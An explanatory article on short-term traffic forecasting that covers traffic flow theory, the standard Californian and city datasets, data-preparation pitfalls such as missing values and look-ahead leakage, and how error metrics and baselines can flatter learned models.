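# Short-term traffic forecasting: how learned models are built, scored and compared with simple baselines

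## What a traffic forecast predicts

Short-term traffic forecasting estimates road conditions from a few minutes to a few hours ahead. A forecaster combines historical records with live readings from roadside sensors or vehicles to predict, for example, the speed on a stretch of motorway at 17:30 or how long a trip will take for a driver who leaves now. Road authorities, navigation companies and freight operators use these forecasts. The methods range from repeating the latest reading to training large neural networks, and much of the research concerns how much better the networks predict than simpler methods.

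### Flow, speed, density and occupancy

Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a point per unit of time, usually given per hour and per lane. Density is the number of vehicles on a length of road at one moment. In *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2024) define both over a small box of road and time, 0.02 miles by 4 seconds. Flow is then the total distance vehicles drive inside the box divided by the box's area, and density is the total time they spend in it divided by the same area. Speed is flow divided by density.

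Few instruments measure density directly. The most common roadside sensor is the inductive loop, which the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes as a wire coil in the road carrying a low-voltage alternating current. A vehicle above the coil disturbs the current, which lets the electronics detect it. Counting vehicles gives flow. Occupancy, the share of time a vehicle is above the loop, is used to estimate density. If each vehicle covers the detector for about 6.5 metres of its travel, 20 vehicles per kilometre produce an occupancy of 13%. Two loops a few metres apart give speed, from the time a vehicle takes to travel between them. The National Academies' *Leveraging Existing Traffic Signal Assets to Obtain Quality Traffic Counts* (2025) reports that loops count accurately in any weather if agencies calibrate and maintain them.

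Detectors usually report averages, and the type of average affects the reported speed. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing (2010) point out in *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram* that the ordinary mean of the speeds passing a detector overstates speed in congestion. If one car passes at 20 km/h and another at 60, the ordinary mean is 40 km/h. The harmonic mean is 30 km/h, because it gives more weight to the slow car, which spends longer on the road.

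Phones and in-car units report positions instead, and software turns successive positions into speeds on road segments, including streets without loops. *Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Forecasting on Metropolis-Scale Road Networks* (Velikonivtsev, Bazhenov and colleagues, 2025) derived speed and volume every five minutes for almost 100,000 road segments in a city of about 5.5 million people. When no vehicle with GPS crossed a segment in five minutes, its speed was missing and its volume was zero. Between 5% and 25% of speeds were missing, mostly at night. Many vehicle-based feeds have no volumes. FHWA has for years bought travel times and speeds at five-minute intervals for the main US highways, according to its *2022 Urban Congestion Trends*. *Wisconsin Highway Delay Causation Study* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) had to estimate the hourly flows to go with such speeds from annual average counts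 and typical daily profiles.

### How flow depends on density

A common simplification draws traffic flow against density as a triangle. For a motorway lane with a free speed of 100 km/h, a capacity of 2,000 vehicles per hour, and room for 145 stationary vehicles per kilometre, flow rises in a straight line until density reaches 20 vehicles per kilometre, then falls in a straight line to zero at 145.

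| Density (vehicles/km) | Occupancy | Flow (vehicles/h) | Speed (km/h) | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5% | 1,000 | 100 | Light traffic |
| 20 | 13% | 2,000 | 100 | Capacity |
| 45 | 29% | 1,600 | 36 | Dense queue |
| 82.5 | 54% | 1,000 | 12 | Crawling queue |
| 145 | 94% | 0 | 0 | Standstill |

A flow of 1,000 vehicles per hour can occur with cars moving at 100 km/h or at 12 km/h, so speed or occupancy is needed to distinguish a free-flowing road from a jammed one. Real readings scatter widely in congestion instead of following the triangle neatly, and Treiber and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether a single curve underlies them at all.

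### How a jam forms and grows

Motorway jams start at bottlenecks, where more traffic arrives than the road can carry. An on-ramp, a lost lane, a hill or a crash can create one. Treiber and colleagues cite a study of about 400 congestion patterns on the German A5 that found an apparent bottleneck in every case. When a driver meets a jam with no visible cause, the cause is usually further down the road.

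*Queueing and Traffic Flow*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, divides the onset of congestion into phases. At first, density rises while speed stays steady. As more vehicles join, speed falls but flow stays high. Then flow falls too. The sudden change from free-flowing to congested traffic is called breakdown, and a small disturbance, such as an abrupt lane change, usually triggers it. Demand near capacity makes a breakdown likely but doesn't determine exactly when it will happen.

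After traffic breaks down, a bottleneck often passes fewer vehicles than before, which engineers call the capacity drop. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, review measured drops of 3% to 18% across sites, and of 5% to 18% at a single merge on different occasions. They attribute the drop mainly to drivers who are briefly slow to accelerate away from the queue. In drone footage from Nanjing, two such drivers reacted about 3.5 and 4.2 seconds late, and each left a gap in front that the traffic behind could not fill. For hills and tunnels, *Empirical Validation of Continuum Traffic Flow Model of Capacity Drop* (2025) reports a usual drop of around 10%.

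Some economists doubt that capacity drops when a queue forms. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (2021) cites reported drops of 2% to 25%, then describes a study by Anderson and Davis, who averaged data from several hundred days at three Californian bottlenecks and found no drop. Different definitions of capacity may explain part of the disagreement. Some engineers define it as the highest five-minute flow before the queue forms, and the highest of many noisy readings will exceed a later average even if the underlying flow hasn't changed.

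The size of the drop matters to a forecaster because it affects how long a jam lasts. If a road narrows from three lanes to two, and each lane behaves as in the table, the two lanes can carry 4,000 vehicles per hour. Suppose 4,400 vehicles arrive between 7:00 and 8:00. With a 10% drop, only 3,600 get through, leaving a queue of 800 at 8:00. If arrivals then fall to 2,800 per hour, the queue clears at 9:00. Without the drop, the queue at 8:00 would be 400 vehicles and would clear by 8:20.

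Meanwhile the queue spreads upstream. In the three-lane section behind the bottleneck, the 3,600 vehicles per hour that get through amount to 1,200 per lane. On the congested side of the triangle, that flow corresponds to 70 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, moving at about 17 km/h. The arriving traffic has only about 15 vehicles per kilometre in each lane. Dividing the surplus of 800 vehicles per hour by the difference in density over all three lanes (about 166 vehicles per kilometre) shows that the queue's tail moves upstream at roughly 4.8 km/h. Treiber and colleagues state that the tail has no characteristic speed, and that it moves upstream while arrivals exceed discharge and retreats when they fall below it.

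### Why neighbouring sensors help

Disturbances inside the queue are far more regular than its tail. When a driver brakes, the next one brakes a moment later, and the slowdown travels backwards through the traffic as a stop-and-go wave. Treiber and colleagues give 15 to 20 km/h as the typical speed of these waves in several countries, whatever the kind of congestion. The falling side of the triangle above has a slope of 16 km/h, which is the wave speed it implies. *Calibration and validation of models describing the spatiotemporal evolution of congested traffic* (2010) found 16 to 17 km/h in long jams on a German motorway and about 18 km/h for isolated waves. The dips at successive detectors lined up once each detector's readings were shifted in time to allow for a wave at 16 km/h.

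American data agree fairly well. Ji and colleagues analysed 47 hours of camera records from a 6.75 km stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville. They counted traffic below 15 mph as part of a wave and found that the leading edges travelled at 11.7 to 12.8 mph (about 19 to 21 km/h) on average, depending on the lane. Between 85% and 98% of those edges kept close to a constant speed. The averages leave out waves that travelled less than half a mile, whose speeds were close to random.

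Congestion waves travel upstream, so a detector 4 km downstream can give about 15 minutes' notice of a wave moving at 16 km/h. *Correlations in Motion* (2024) calculated the speed of congestion on the German A3 from the lag between successive sections' responses to it. In free-flowing traffic the useful detector is upstream, because a surge of vehicles moves forward at the vehicles' own speed, about 100 km/h.

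Neighbouring detectors can give only limited warning of an approaching jam wave. An hour's notice would require a wave that started 16 km away and lasted the whole distance. Detectors on most German motorways stand 1 to 3 km apart, which Treiber and colleagues note is about the length of many waves, so a wave can be hard to follow from one detector to the next. The shortest waves recur about every four minutes, so five-minute averages smooth them out. Neighbouring detectors also have no record of a jam before it starts.

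### Jams that repeat and jams that do not

Recurrent congestion happens at the same place and time of day. FHWA describes it as routine enough that its cause, location, time and duration are predictable, and attributes it only to bottlenecks and poorly working signals. Non-recurrent congestion comes from crashes, roadworks, weather and special events. Forecasters can predict much of a recurrent jam from the calendar and a long record of past traffic. They can't include a crash in a forecast made before it happens, and even afterwards they have to guess how long the lanes will stay shut.

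In the best-known official breakdown, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA, 2008) attributes 40% of national congestion to bottlenecks, 25% to incidents, 15% to bad weather, 10% to work zones, 5% to poor signal timing, and 5% to special events and other causes. On that basis, FHWA's *Reducing Non-Recurring Congestion* says that about half of congestion is non-recurring. FHWA calls the figures a composite "best estimate" from two modelling studies, neither of which covered every cause, and warns that local conditions vary widely.

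A later project used a year of observed speeds from 2019 instead of modelling, and matched them to reports of crashes, roadworks and weather. Its results, in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Identifying and Quantifying the Causes of Congestion*, show that 32% of congestion was recurrent, 19% was due to signals, 9% to incidents alone, 2% to weather alone and 1% to work zones alone. Another 24% was due to combinations of causes, and 12% had no identified cause.

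Kim and colleagues found a very different share for Wisconsin, where they classed 73% to 75% of delay as non-recurrent in 2019, 2023 and 2024. Most of the difference comes from their definition. They built a baseline for each road segment from periods without recorded events and counted all delay above it as non-recurrent, whether or not they could find a cause. In 2024, work zones accounted for about 24% of all delay, while crashes, heavy weather and holidays each accounted for less than 5%. Much of the rest was unexplained delay on roads with signals. The share of delay that a forecaster could in principle anticipate from routine therefore depends a good deal on how much day-to-day variation counts as routine. About half is a fair rough figure for the United States, with a wide margin of error.

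### The standard forecasting task

Most research on learned models uses one fixed version of the problem. There are N sensors, each with a reading every five minutes. Write X(t) for the list of N readings at time t. The model receives the last 12 lists, one hour of data, and must return the next 12:

(X(t−11), …, X(t)) → (X̂(t+1), …, X̂(t+12))

The hat marks a predicted value. The hour of past readings is called the input window, and how far ahead a prediction is made is its horizon, so the twelfth output has a horizon of 60 minutes. One widely used Los Angeles dataset has 207 sensors, so each forecast consists of 2,484 numbers, 12 for each sensor.

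The model usually receives a map of the sensors as well. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe the common method for building one in *LargeST*, a collection of Californian traffic data. Each pair of sensors gets a weight exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the driving distance between them and σ is the standard deviation of all these distances. Weights below a threshold become zero. With their threshold of 0.01, sensors further apart than about 2.1σ have no direct link.

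The step length is a convention and can vary. Liu and colleagues kept 12 input steps and 12 output steps for their own tests but averaged the data into 15-minute steps, so their furthest forecast was three hours ahead. An hour of readings doesn't include the previous day's rush hour, so researchers commonly add the time of day and the day of the week as inputs. It doesn't include roadworks schedules or crash reports either, unless someone supplies them.

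### Speed, flow, travel time or a warning

The same 12-in, 12-out frame can forecast speed or flow, which behave differently in a breakdown. In the lane-drop example, a sensor just upstream of the bottleneck would record flow falling 18%, from 1,467 to 1,200 vehicles per hour per lane, and speed falling from 100 km/h to 17 km/h. A flow forecast can therefore miss a jam and still score well. Flow forecasts are most useful to engineers who run traffic signals and ramp meters (signals that hold back vehicles joining a motorway), because these engineers have to divide capacity among vehicles. Speed forecasts suit traffic maps and control rooms, where people need to know which roads are slow.

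Drivers and shippers mostly want to know travel time, which navigation services show as an estimated time of arrival, or ETA. Forecasting it requires the speed on each segment of the route at the moment the vehicle will reach it. If traffic on a clear 20 km route is moving at 100 km/h, current speeds give a travel time of 12 minutes, but the trip takes 30 if the second half slows to 25 km/h before the driver gets there. Many users also care about how long a trip takes on bad days. FHWA's *Urban Congestion Trends* gives the example of a trip that takes 20 minutes on an open road. A planning time index of 1.60 means that this trip takes more than 32 minutes on about the worst working day of the month.

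The remaining kind of forecast predicts whether a place will be congested within, for example, the next half hour, either as a yes or no or as a probability. Operators want it because ramp metering is more useful before a breakdown than after one. The answer depends on the threshold for congestion, which varies by agency. According to Kim and colleagues, Minnesota counts a freeway as congested at 45 mph or below. Pennsylvania's threshold is 65% of free-flow speed for at least two minutes, and Oregon's is 60% for at least five. On a road with a free-flow speed of 65 mph, traffic that settles at 41 mph is congested in Minnesota and Pennsylvania but not in Oregon.

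## Preparing the data

Before training a model, a forecaster has to decide which readings to use, how to handle missing ones, which period to hold back for testing, and how to describe the links between sensors. Most researchers copy these choices from whoever published the dataset, but the details still vary between papers, and the results vary with them. *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares published errors for the same models on the same data. For the graph model Graph WaveNet on the PEMS04 dataset, the average error ranged from 19.36 to 28.15 vehicles per five minutes, although every paper used 12 time steps of input to predict the next 12. The researchers' own run gave 18.80, a third below the worst published figure. They attribute the differences to data processing, training settings and the code that computes the errors.

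### The standard datasets

Most public data for this problem come from California, where the state transport department (Caltrans) collects detector readings in its Performance Measurement System (PeMS). Li, Yu and colleagues assembled the two most popular datasets in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (2017). METR-LA contains speeds from loop detectors on the highways of Los Angeles County, and PEMS-BAY contains speeds from PeMS sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08 are numbered by Caltrans district. All the datasets below use five-minute intervals.

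| Dataset | Quantity | Places | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Speed | 207 sensors | 1 March to 27 June 2012 | 119 |
| PEMS-BAY | Speed | 325 sensors | 1 January to 30 June 2017 | 181 |
| PEMS03 | Flow | 358 sensors | 1 September to 30 November 2018 | 91 |
| PEMS04 | Flow | 307 sensors | 1 January to 28 February 2018 | 59 |
| PEMS07 | Flow | 883 sensors | 1 May to 6 August 2017 | 98 |
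| PEMS08 | Flow | 170 sensors | 1 July to 31 August 2016 | 62 |
| LargeST | Flow | 8,600 sensors | 2017 to 2021 | 1,826 |
| city-traffic-M | Speed and volume | 53,530 segments | 1 July to 1 November 2024 | 123 |
| city-traffic-L | Speed and volume | 94,009 segments | 1 July to 1 November 2024 | 123 |

The dates above come from Liu and colleagues and match the number of time steps in the files. Li and colleagues give slightly different end dates for their two datasets.

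Liu and colleagues built LargeST because the other datasets were small. They started from 18,954 PeMS detectors, kept those on the main carriageway, and dropped any without coordinates or very far from the rest. The result has 4.52 billion readings, compared with about 7 million in METR-LA. Few research models can train on all of it, so LargeST also includes subsets for Greater Los Angeles (3,834 sensors), the Bay Area (2,352) and San Diego (716).

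Velikonivtsev and colleagues took their two city datasets from an online map and navigation service, and included every road segment within 15 km of each city's centre. The service counts only vehicles that transmit GPS signals, so the recorded volumes are lower than the true ones, but they follow the rise and fall of traffic well. Each segment has 26 fixed attributes, such as its speed limit and whether it ends at a crosswalk. The timestamps are in UTC, while the cities are three and five hours ahead, so a time-of-day feature taken directly from them places the 8 a.m. rush at 5 a.m. in one city and 3 a.m. in the other.

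### What a few months of motorway data leave out

The six small datasets all cover Californian motorways, for about six months at most, and the most obvious gap is city streets. Velikonivtsev and colleagues point out that motorway sensors stand far apart, most have only two direct neighbours (the one before and the one after on the same road), and few are near an intersection. Street traffic also depends on features that motorways lack, such as crosswalks. In both of the cities they studied, average speed was much lower on segments that end at a crosswalk. A good result on METR-LA is therefore little evidence that a model will work on roads with traffic lights.

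PEMS04 also misses most seasonal changes because it contains only January and February. Liu and colleagues found that peak-hour flow across California in 2019 rose from January to May, fluctuated over the summer and fell from October to December. A model trained on PEMS04 can't learn July traffic patterns, and testing it on the same dataset won't show how it performs in July.

The third gap is data on changes in how people travel. METR-LA is from 2012, long before remote work became common. LargeST covers the pandemic, so in principle it could be used to test how a model trained on 2019 data performs in 2020, but Liu and colleagues used only 2019 in their experiments so that the slower models could finish. The city datasets fill the first gap but not the others, since they cover four months in two cities. None of the datasets includes a log of crashes or roadworks.

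### Where the readings come from

Some of the numbers in these files are already estimates. Bickel, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Measuring Traffic*, describe how PeMS worked when it received data from about 22,000 loop detectors every 30 seconds. Most Californian detectors are single loops, which report flow and occupancy but not speed. PeMS worked out the speed from the typical length of a vehicle:

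speed = (number of vehicles × typical length) / (occupancy × duration)

If 100 vehicles pass in five minutes and occupancy is 10%, vehicles cover the loop for a total of 30 seconds. If each one covers it for 6.5 metres of its travel, the average speed is 650 metres in 30 seconds, or 78 km/h. If more lorries than usual raise the true average length to 7.5 metres, the real speed is 90 km/h. PeMS allowed for this by storing a typical length for each lane, weekday and five-minute slot. The estimates were still poor at night, when the average depends on only a few vehicles. On one stretch of Interstate 80, the raw estimate rose to 120 mph at about 1 a.m. and then dropped to 30, while the true speed stayed near 64. PeMS therefore smoothed the estimates, more heavily when there were fewer vehicles. If the system still worked this way in 2017, many PEMS-BAY speeds are smoothed estimates, and a forecast's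 score depends partly on how well it predicts the effects of the smoothing.

Loops also fail, sometimes while still reporting data. Bickel and colleagues list sensors that stick on or off and sensors that pick up vehicles in the next lane. A reading of zero flow and zero occupancy is ambiguous, because a broken detector produces it all day and a working one produces it whenever the road is empty. One 30-second sample can't distinguish the two, so PeMS tested each detector on a whole day of data. It counted the samples with zero occupancy, with occupancy but no vehicles, and with occupancy above 35%, and it measured how much the occupancy varied. PeMS marked a detector as bad for the entire day if it failed any of these tests.

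This test needs a full day of data, so the live system used the previous day's result. Someone cleaning an archive later can use the result for the day itself. Historical data may therefore be cleaner than the live data a forecast has to use.

### Zeros that are not zeros

METR-LA records missing speeds as zero. *Graph Convolutional Networks for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Values* (Zuo, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2022) reports that 8.11% of the readings are zeros, or about 575,000 of 7.1 million. On average, 17 of the 207 sensors have no reading at any given moment, but the gaps are unevenly distributed. A fault at the control centre removes readings from every sensor at once, a power failure removes one sensor's readings for hours, and small errors remove single readings. PEMS-BAY has only 521 zeros among nearly 17 million readings, because the data provider had already filled most of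 its gaps.

In the flow datasets, a zero may be a real measurement, since there may be no vehicles passing a sensor in five minutes at 3 a.m. Zuo and colleagues object that many methods treat all zeros as missing, and so replace real zeros with invented traffic counts. The city datasets avoid this confusion by leaving the speed blank when the volume is zero.

Many well-known graph models, including the one by Li and colleagues, treat zeros in their input as real readings, so a dead sensor looks the same as a stationary queue. Researchers usually leave missing values out when they compute the error, so models aren't penalised for failing to predict these zeros, but the zeros remain in the input.

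Zuo and colleagues built a network that receives a list of which readings are missing and estimates each one from recent readings, nearby sensors, and the same hour on earlier days and weeks. On the original METR-LA data, its average error for forecasts an hour ahead was 3.54 mph, compared with 3.52 for Graph WaveNet, which treats the zeros that mark missing readings as real speeds. With 8% of readings missing, the special treatment gained nothing on average, perhaps because a large network can learn that a sudden zero beside normal neighbours means a fault. The argument for it depends on feeds with more gaps, which researchers imitate by deleting readings. *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data* (2019) sets 10%, 20% or 40% of the input speeds to zero at random. Random deletions are easier to repair than real outages, since the readings just before and after usually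 survive.

### Filling gaps without using the future

Researchers commonly fill gaps in the data by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between the last reading before a gap and the first one after it. *Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks* (Yu, Yin and Zhu, 2017) used this method, as did *HAGCN* (2022) for PEMS04 and PEMS08.

If a sensor reports 60 mph at 17:00, nothing at 17:05 and 17:10, and 20 mph at 17:15, interpolation fills the gap with 47 and 33 mph. A model forecasting at 17:10 then receives inputs in which speed is already falling steeply, and it will predict a jam. But the filled values depend on the 17:15 reading, which didn't exist at 17:10. In live use, the model would have had the 60 mph reading followed by two missing values. The test therefore overstates how well the model predicts jams.

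Linear interpolation across a gap in the sensor data leaks future values only if the gap is still open at the time of the forecast, because otherwise both endpoints are in the past. The leak can't matter in PEMS-BAY, which has 521 zeros, but it could in a dataset with as many long gaps as METR-LA.

Researchers in finance call this look-ahead bias. *Covariance Matrix Analysis for Optimal Portfolio Selection* (2024) notes that even filling gaps with a column's mean or median introduces it, since both are calculated from the whole column, including later values. Its remedy is forward-filling, which repeats the last valid reading. In the example, that gives 60 and 60, which is inaccurate but uses no later readings. *Bayesian Imputation with Optimal Look-Ahead-Bias and Variance Tradeoff* (2022) treats the choice as a compromise, because using later observations makes the filled values less noisy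 but adds look-ahead bias. Traffic forecasters have less reason to compromise, since their models must eventually run on a live feed.

Readings from other sensors fill a gap better than repeating the last reading. For each pair of loops at the same spot, PeMS fitted a straight line to past data to predict the flow in one lane from the flow in the other. When a loop failed, the system averaged the predictions from the loops that still worked. Each prediction uses only readings from the same moment, so no future data leaks in, but the method fails when the whole station goes down. Many other methods are more elaborate, and *A Survey and Benchmarking of Spatial-Temporal Traffic Data Imputation Models* (2024) compares 11 of them under different patterns and rates of missing data.

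Filled values cause a separate problem when they are used as prediction targets. Linear interpolation replaces missing readings with a straight line, which is easier to forecast than real traffic, so scoring a model against those readings overstates its accuracy.

### Splitting by date

Researchers divide a dataset into a training part, from which the model learns, a validation part, which they use to choose settings, and a test part for the final score. Traffic data has to be split in chronological order. The usual method cuts the record into windows of 24 steps, 12 for input and 12 for output, with a new window starting every five minutes, so neighbouring windows share 23 steps. If researchers assigned 70% of the windows to training at random, about 91% of the test windows would have an immediate neighbour in the training set, and the model would have trained on nearly all the values it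 was then tested on.

Li and colleagues used the first 70% of METR-LA and PEMS-BAY for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing. The usual split for the four PEMS flow datasets is 60%, 20% and 20%. The resulting test periods are short. For METR-LA, the test period runs from about 4 to 27 June 2012. For PEMS04, it runs from 17 to 28 February 2018, which includes two weekends, a public holiday and seven working days. Small differences between models on such a short test may be due to one unusual afternoon.

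Splitting the data by date also puts the training and test sets in different seasons. Liu and colleagues divided 2019 into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Their models trained on January to early August and were tested on 20 October to 31 December, when flows were declining and Thanksgiving and Christmas fell. This split resembles real use, where models always forecast dates later than their training data, but part of the test error comes from the change of season and the holidays.

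Some researchers make the test easier by leaving out some days. Yu and colleagues kept only working days, "to eliminate atypical traffic". Their errors aren't comparable with those from a dataset that includes weekends, and a forecasting service has to predict traffic every day.

### Normalising

Neural networks train better on small numbers, so researchers rescale the readings first. Most subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, then convert the forecasts back. The mean and standard deviation have to come from the training data alone, as they do in *HAGCN*. Including the test data would leak information to the model about whether the test period is busier or quieter than the training period. The leak is larger when the two periods differ more, for example because of a holiday season or a pandemic.

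Missing readings recorded as zeros also distort normalisation. If the real speeds average 58 mph and 8.11% of the entries are false zeros, the column's mean is 53.3 mph. Standardising with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 15 turns a false zero into −3.7, an extreme value. Zuo and colleagues instead divide by the highest speed in the training data, so a zero stays zero and remains easy to recognise.

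### Building the road graph

A graph model receives the sensor map as an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per sensor. Its entries are the distance weights described earlier, exp(−d²/σ²), with those below a cut-off set to zero. Yu and colleagues set σ² to 10 and the cut-off to 0.5.

If distances are in kilometres and sensor B is 2 km beyond sensor A on the same carriageway, d² is 4, d²/σ² is 0.4, and the weight is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so 0.67 goes into row A, column B. For sensor C, 3 km beyond A, the weight is exp(−0.9), or 0.41, so the entry is zero. The cut-off of 0.5 therefore limits links to sensors within 2.6 km. With the same σ², Liu and colleagues' cut-off of 0.01 would keep the link to C and extend the limit to 6.8 km, and no theory of traffic favours one cut-off over the other.

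The entry in row B, column A is different because a driver going from B back to A has to leave at the next exit and return on the other side, which might take 7 km. The weight is then 0.007, and both cut-offs remove it. Driving distance has the clear advantage of treating two sensors on opposite carriageways as far apart even when they stand a few metres from each other, since one side may be jammed and the other clear. But it produces a one-way link from A to B, while stop-and-go waves travel from B to A. Li and colleagues deal with this by passing information along each link in both directions.

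The resulting graphs differ widely in density. METR-LA has about 7 links per sensor and LargeST has 23, although Liu and colleagues looked up driving distances only for sensors within 4 km of each other. The four PEMS flow datasets have between 1.0 and 1.6. PEMS07 has 865 links for 883 sensors, so its graph must consist of at least 18 separate pieces. A test on PEMS07 can therefore show little about how much a graph improves forecasts.

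Velikonivtsev and colleagues did not need the formula because they had data for every street. They linked two segments if the segments touched and traffic rules allowed driving from one to the other, which gave 164,424 one-way links in the larger city.

### A sensor's own past and its neighbours

Before training any model, Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, measured how much a sensor's neighbours add to its own past readings in METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and the four PEMS flow datasets. For each sensor, they first correlated its current reading with its own earlier readings, at delays of up to three hours. They then summed its neighbours' earlier readings, weighted by the adjacency matrix, and correlated that sum with the sensor's current reading.

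In traffic data, a sensor's current reading correlates strongly with both its own earlier reading and its neighbours' earlier readings, because every sensor gets busy in the morning and quiet at night. A partial correlation measures how much the neighbours' readings add to the sensor's own. A straight-line fit on the sensor's own earlier reading is used to predict both its current reading and its neighbours' earlier readings, and the prediction errors are then correlated. Suppose a sensor's current reading has a correlation of 0.90 with its own earlier reading and 0.85 with its neighbours', and the two earlier readings have a correlation of 0.90 with each other. The partial correlation is then (0.85 − 0.90 × 0.90) / (1 − 0.90²), or about 0.21, because the sensor's own earlier reading already contained most of what the neighbours seemed to contribute.

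In every real dataset, a sensor's own past correlated more strongly with its present than its neighbours' past did. The partial correlation was fairly small but persisted over many delays.

The neighbours' contribution also varied more from place to place than that of a sensor's own past, which was much the same everywhere. Neighbours were informative at some sensors and nearly useless at others. Martin and colleagues measured this variation by dividing the spread of the correlations across sensors by their typical size. For a sensor's own past, this ratio was between 0.04 and 0.09 in five of the datasets and 0.22 in METR-LA, where missing readings may partly explain the higher value. For the neighbours' additional signal, it was between 0.46 and 0.71.

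This doesn't prove that neighbours don't matter. The method detects only linear relationships between directly linked sensors, and in the PEMS flow datasets a sensor often has only one such neighbour. It also combines upstream and downstream sensors, though usually only one side gives a useful signal at a time. Summing both sides and averaging over months of mostly free-flowing traffic will dilute the signal from the few hours when one neighbour's readings show a wave before it arrives. In the audit's trials, graph models still beat linear models fitted sensor by sensor on all six traffic datasets, although some of that lead may come from the networks' flexibility rather than from the neighbours.

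## Scoring a forecast

A graph model's lead over a linear one depends on how researchers average the errors. Every published score is an average over many thousands of readings, and the choice of average determines how much each error counts.

### MAE, RMSE and MAPE

Write y for a true reading, ŷ for its forecast and n for the number of readings compared. The three usual measures are:

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷ − y|
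- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (ŷ − y)²]
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (100%/n) Σ |ŷ − y| / y

MAE and RMSE are in the units of the data, such as mph or vehicles per five minutes. MAE gives every mph of error the same weight. RMSE squares the errors before averaging them, so one error of 30 mph counts as much as nine errors of 10 mph. MAPE divides each error by the true value, so an error of 5 mph counts more in a jam than on a clear road.

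When the outcome is uncertain, the best forecast also depends on the measure. Suppose a stretch of road has a 60% chance of running at 62 mph in an hour and a 40% chance of having jammed to 20 mph. The forecast with the lowest expected MAE is the median outcome, 62 mph. For RMSE it is the mean, 45.2 mph, which matches neither outcome. For MAPE it is 20 mph, because an error of 42 mph counts as 210% if the road is jammed but only 68% if it is clear. Most researchers train their networks to minimise MAE, according to Shao and colleagues, and forecasting a jam lowers a network's expected MAE only if the jam is more likely than not.

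Errors also have to be reported in real units. If the standard deviation is 15 mph, a normalised error of 0.2 is 3 mph. Shao and colleagues complain that many papers on other kinds of time series publish only the normalised figure, which makes errors look tiny.

### A missed jam with a good score

Take six hour-ahead speed forecasts for successive five-minute intervals, during which a jam forms:

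| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed (mph) | 64 | 62 | 45 | 28 | 25 | 27 |
| Forecast (mph) | 64 | 63 | 62 | 60 | 58 | 55 |
| Error (mph) | 0 | 1 | 17 | 32 | 33 | 28 |
| Error (% of true speed) | 0 | 2 | 38 | 114 | 132 | 104 |

The errors add up to 111 mph, so the MAE is 18.5 mph. The RMSE is about 23 mph and the MAPE about 65%. All three are high because the forecast missed the jam.

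Suppose readings like these make up 6% of the test data, and the forecast is off by 1 mph on the other 94%. The overall MAE is 0.06 × 18.5 + 0.94 × 1, or 2.05 mph. Although this forecast misses every jam, it would rank second against three published hour-ahead scores on PEMS-BAY. *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting* (Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues, 2026) lists these scores: 1.95 for Chronos-2, a pre-trained time-series model; 2.07 for DCRNN, the graph model by Li and colleagues; and 2.22 for the historical average plus regression.

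The missed jams would show up in the RMSE, which is about 5.7 mph in the example, compared with 4.74 for DCRNN and 5.04 for the plain historical average. The published models therefore don't have this exact pattern of errors, but their MAE alone doesn't show that. MAE can also rank a less useful forecast above a more useful one. A forecast that stayed within 5 mph of the true speed throughout the jams, and was off by 1.9 mph the rest of the time, would have an MAE of up to 2.09 mph and rank below the one that missed every jam.

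Kralj, Giaretta and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Graph Pruning with Sudden-Events Evaluation for Traffic Prediction*, made the same point with real PEMS-BAY data and two artificial forecasts. The first was exactly right except at sudden changes of speed, where it was always more than 10 mph off. The second had small random errors everywhere but was within 10 mph at every sudden change. The first forecast scored better on both MAE (0.09 mph against 1.53) and RMSE (0.99 mph against 1.77), even though it missed every sudden change. Only 8,188 of about 2.5 million readings, or 0.3%, were sudden changes, too few for the large errors there to outweigh the small errors everywhere else, even when the errors were squared.

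### Skill

An MAE of 2 mph means little without knowing how hard the road was to predict. Skill compares the model with a simpler method on the same readings:

skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

A skill of 0 means the model is no better than the baseline, 1 means a perfect forecast, and a negative value means the model is worse than the baseline. In the example, the road was clear at 64 mph an hour before, so persistence would have forecast 64 mph throughout and had an MAE of 22.2 mph. The forecast's skill is 1 − 18.5/22.2, or about 0.17. It is positive even though the forecast missed the jam, because the baseline missed it by slightly more.

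A skill score depends as much on the baseline as on the model. The same hour-ahead PEMS-BAY forecasts from DCRNN, reported above, have a skill of 20% over the historical average (MAE 2.58) but only 7% over the historical average plus regression. Measured by RMSE, their skill over the second baseline is −7%.

A baseline's name can be misleading. Rodrigues (2022), in *On the importance of stationarity, strong baselines and benchmarks*, reran the code behind published traffic papers and found that some "historical averages" were only the mean of the last few readings and ignored the usual value for that hour and weekday. Some baselines labelled ARIMA, a family of statistical models that forecast a series from its own past, used only the latest reading. A model can easily achieve a large skill over either of these baselines.

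### Percentage errors at low speeds and flows

For a given error in vehicles, mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) grows without limit as the true count approaches zero. If the forecast is 10 vehicles and 2 pass in five minutes at 3 a.m., the error is 400%. At rush hour, a forecast of 408 when 400 pass is also out by 8 vehicles, but the error is only 2%. Because MAPE averages these percentages, a nearly empty stretch of night can outweigh a whole day of good forecasts.

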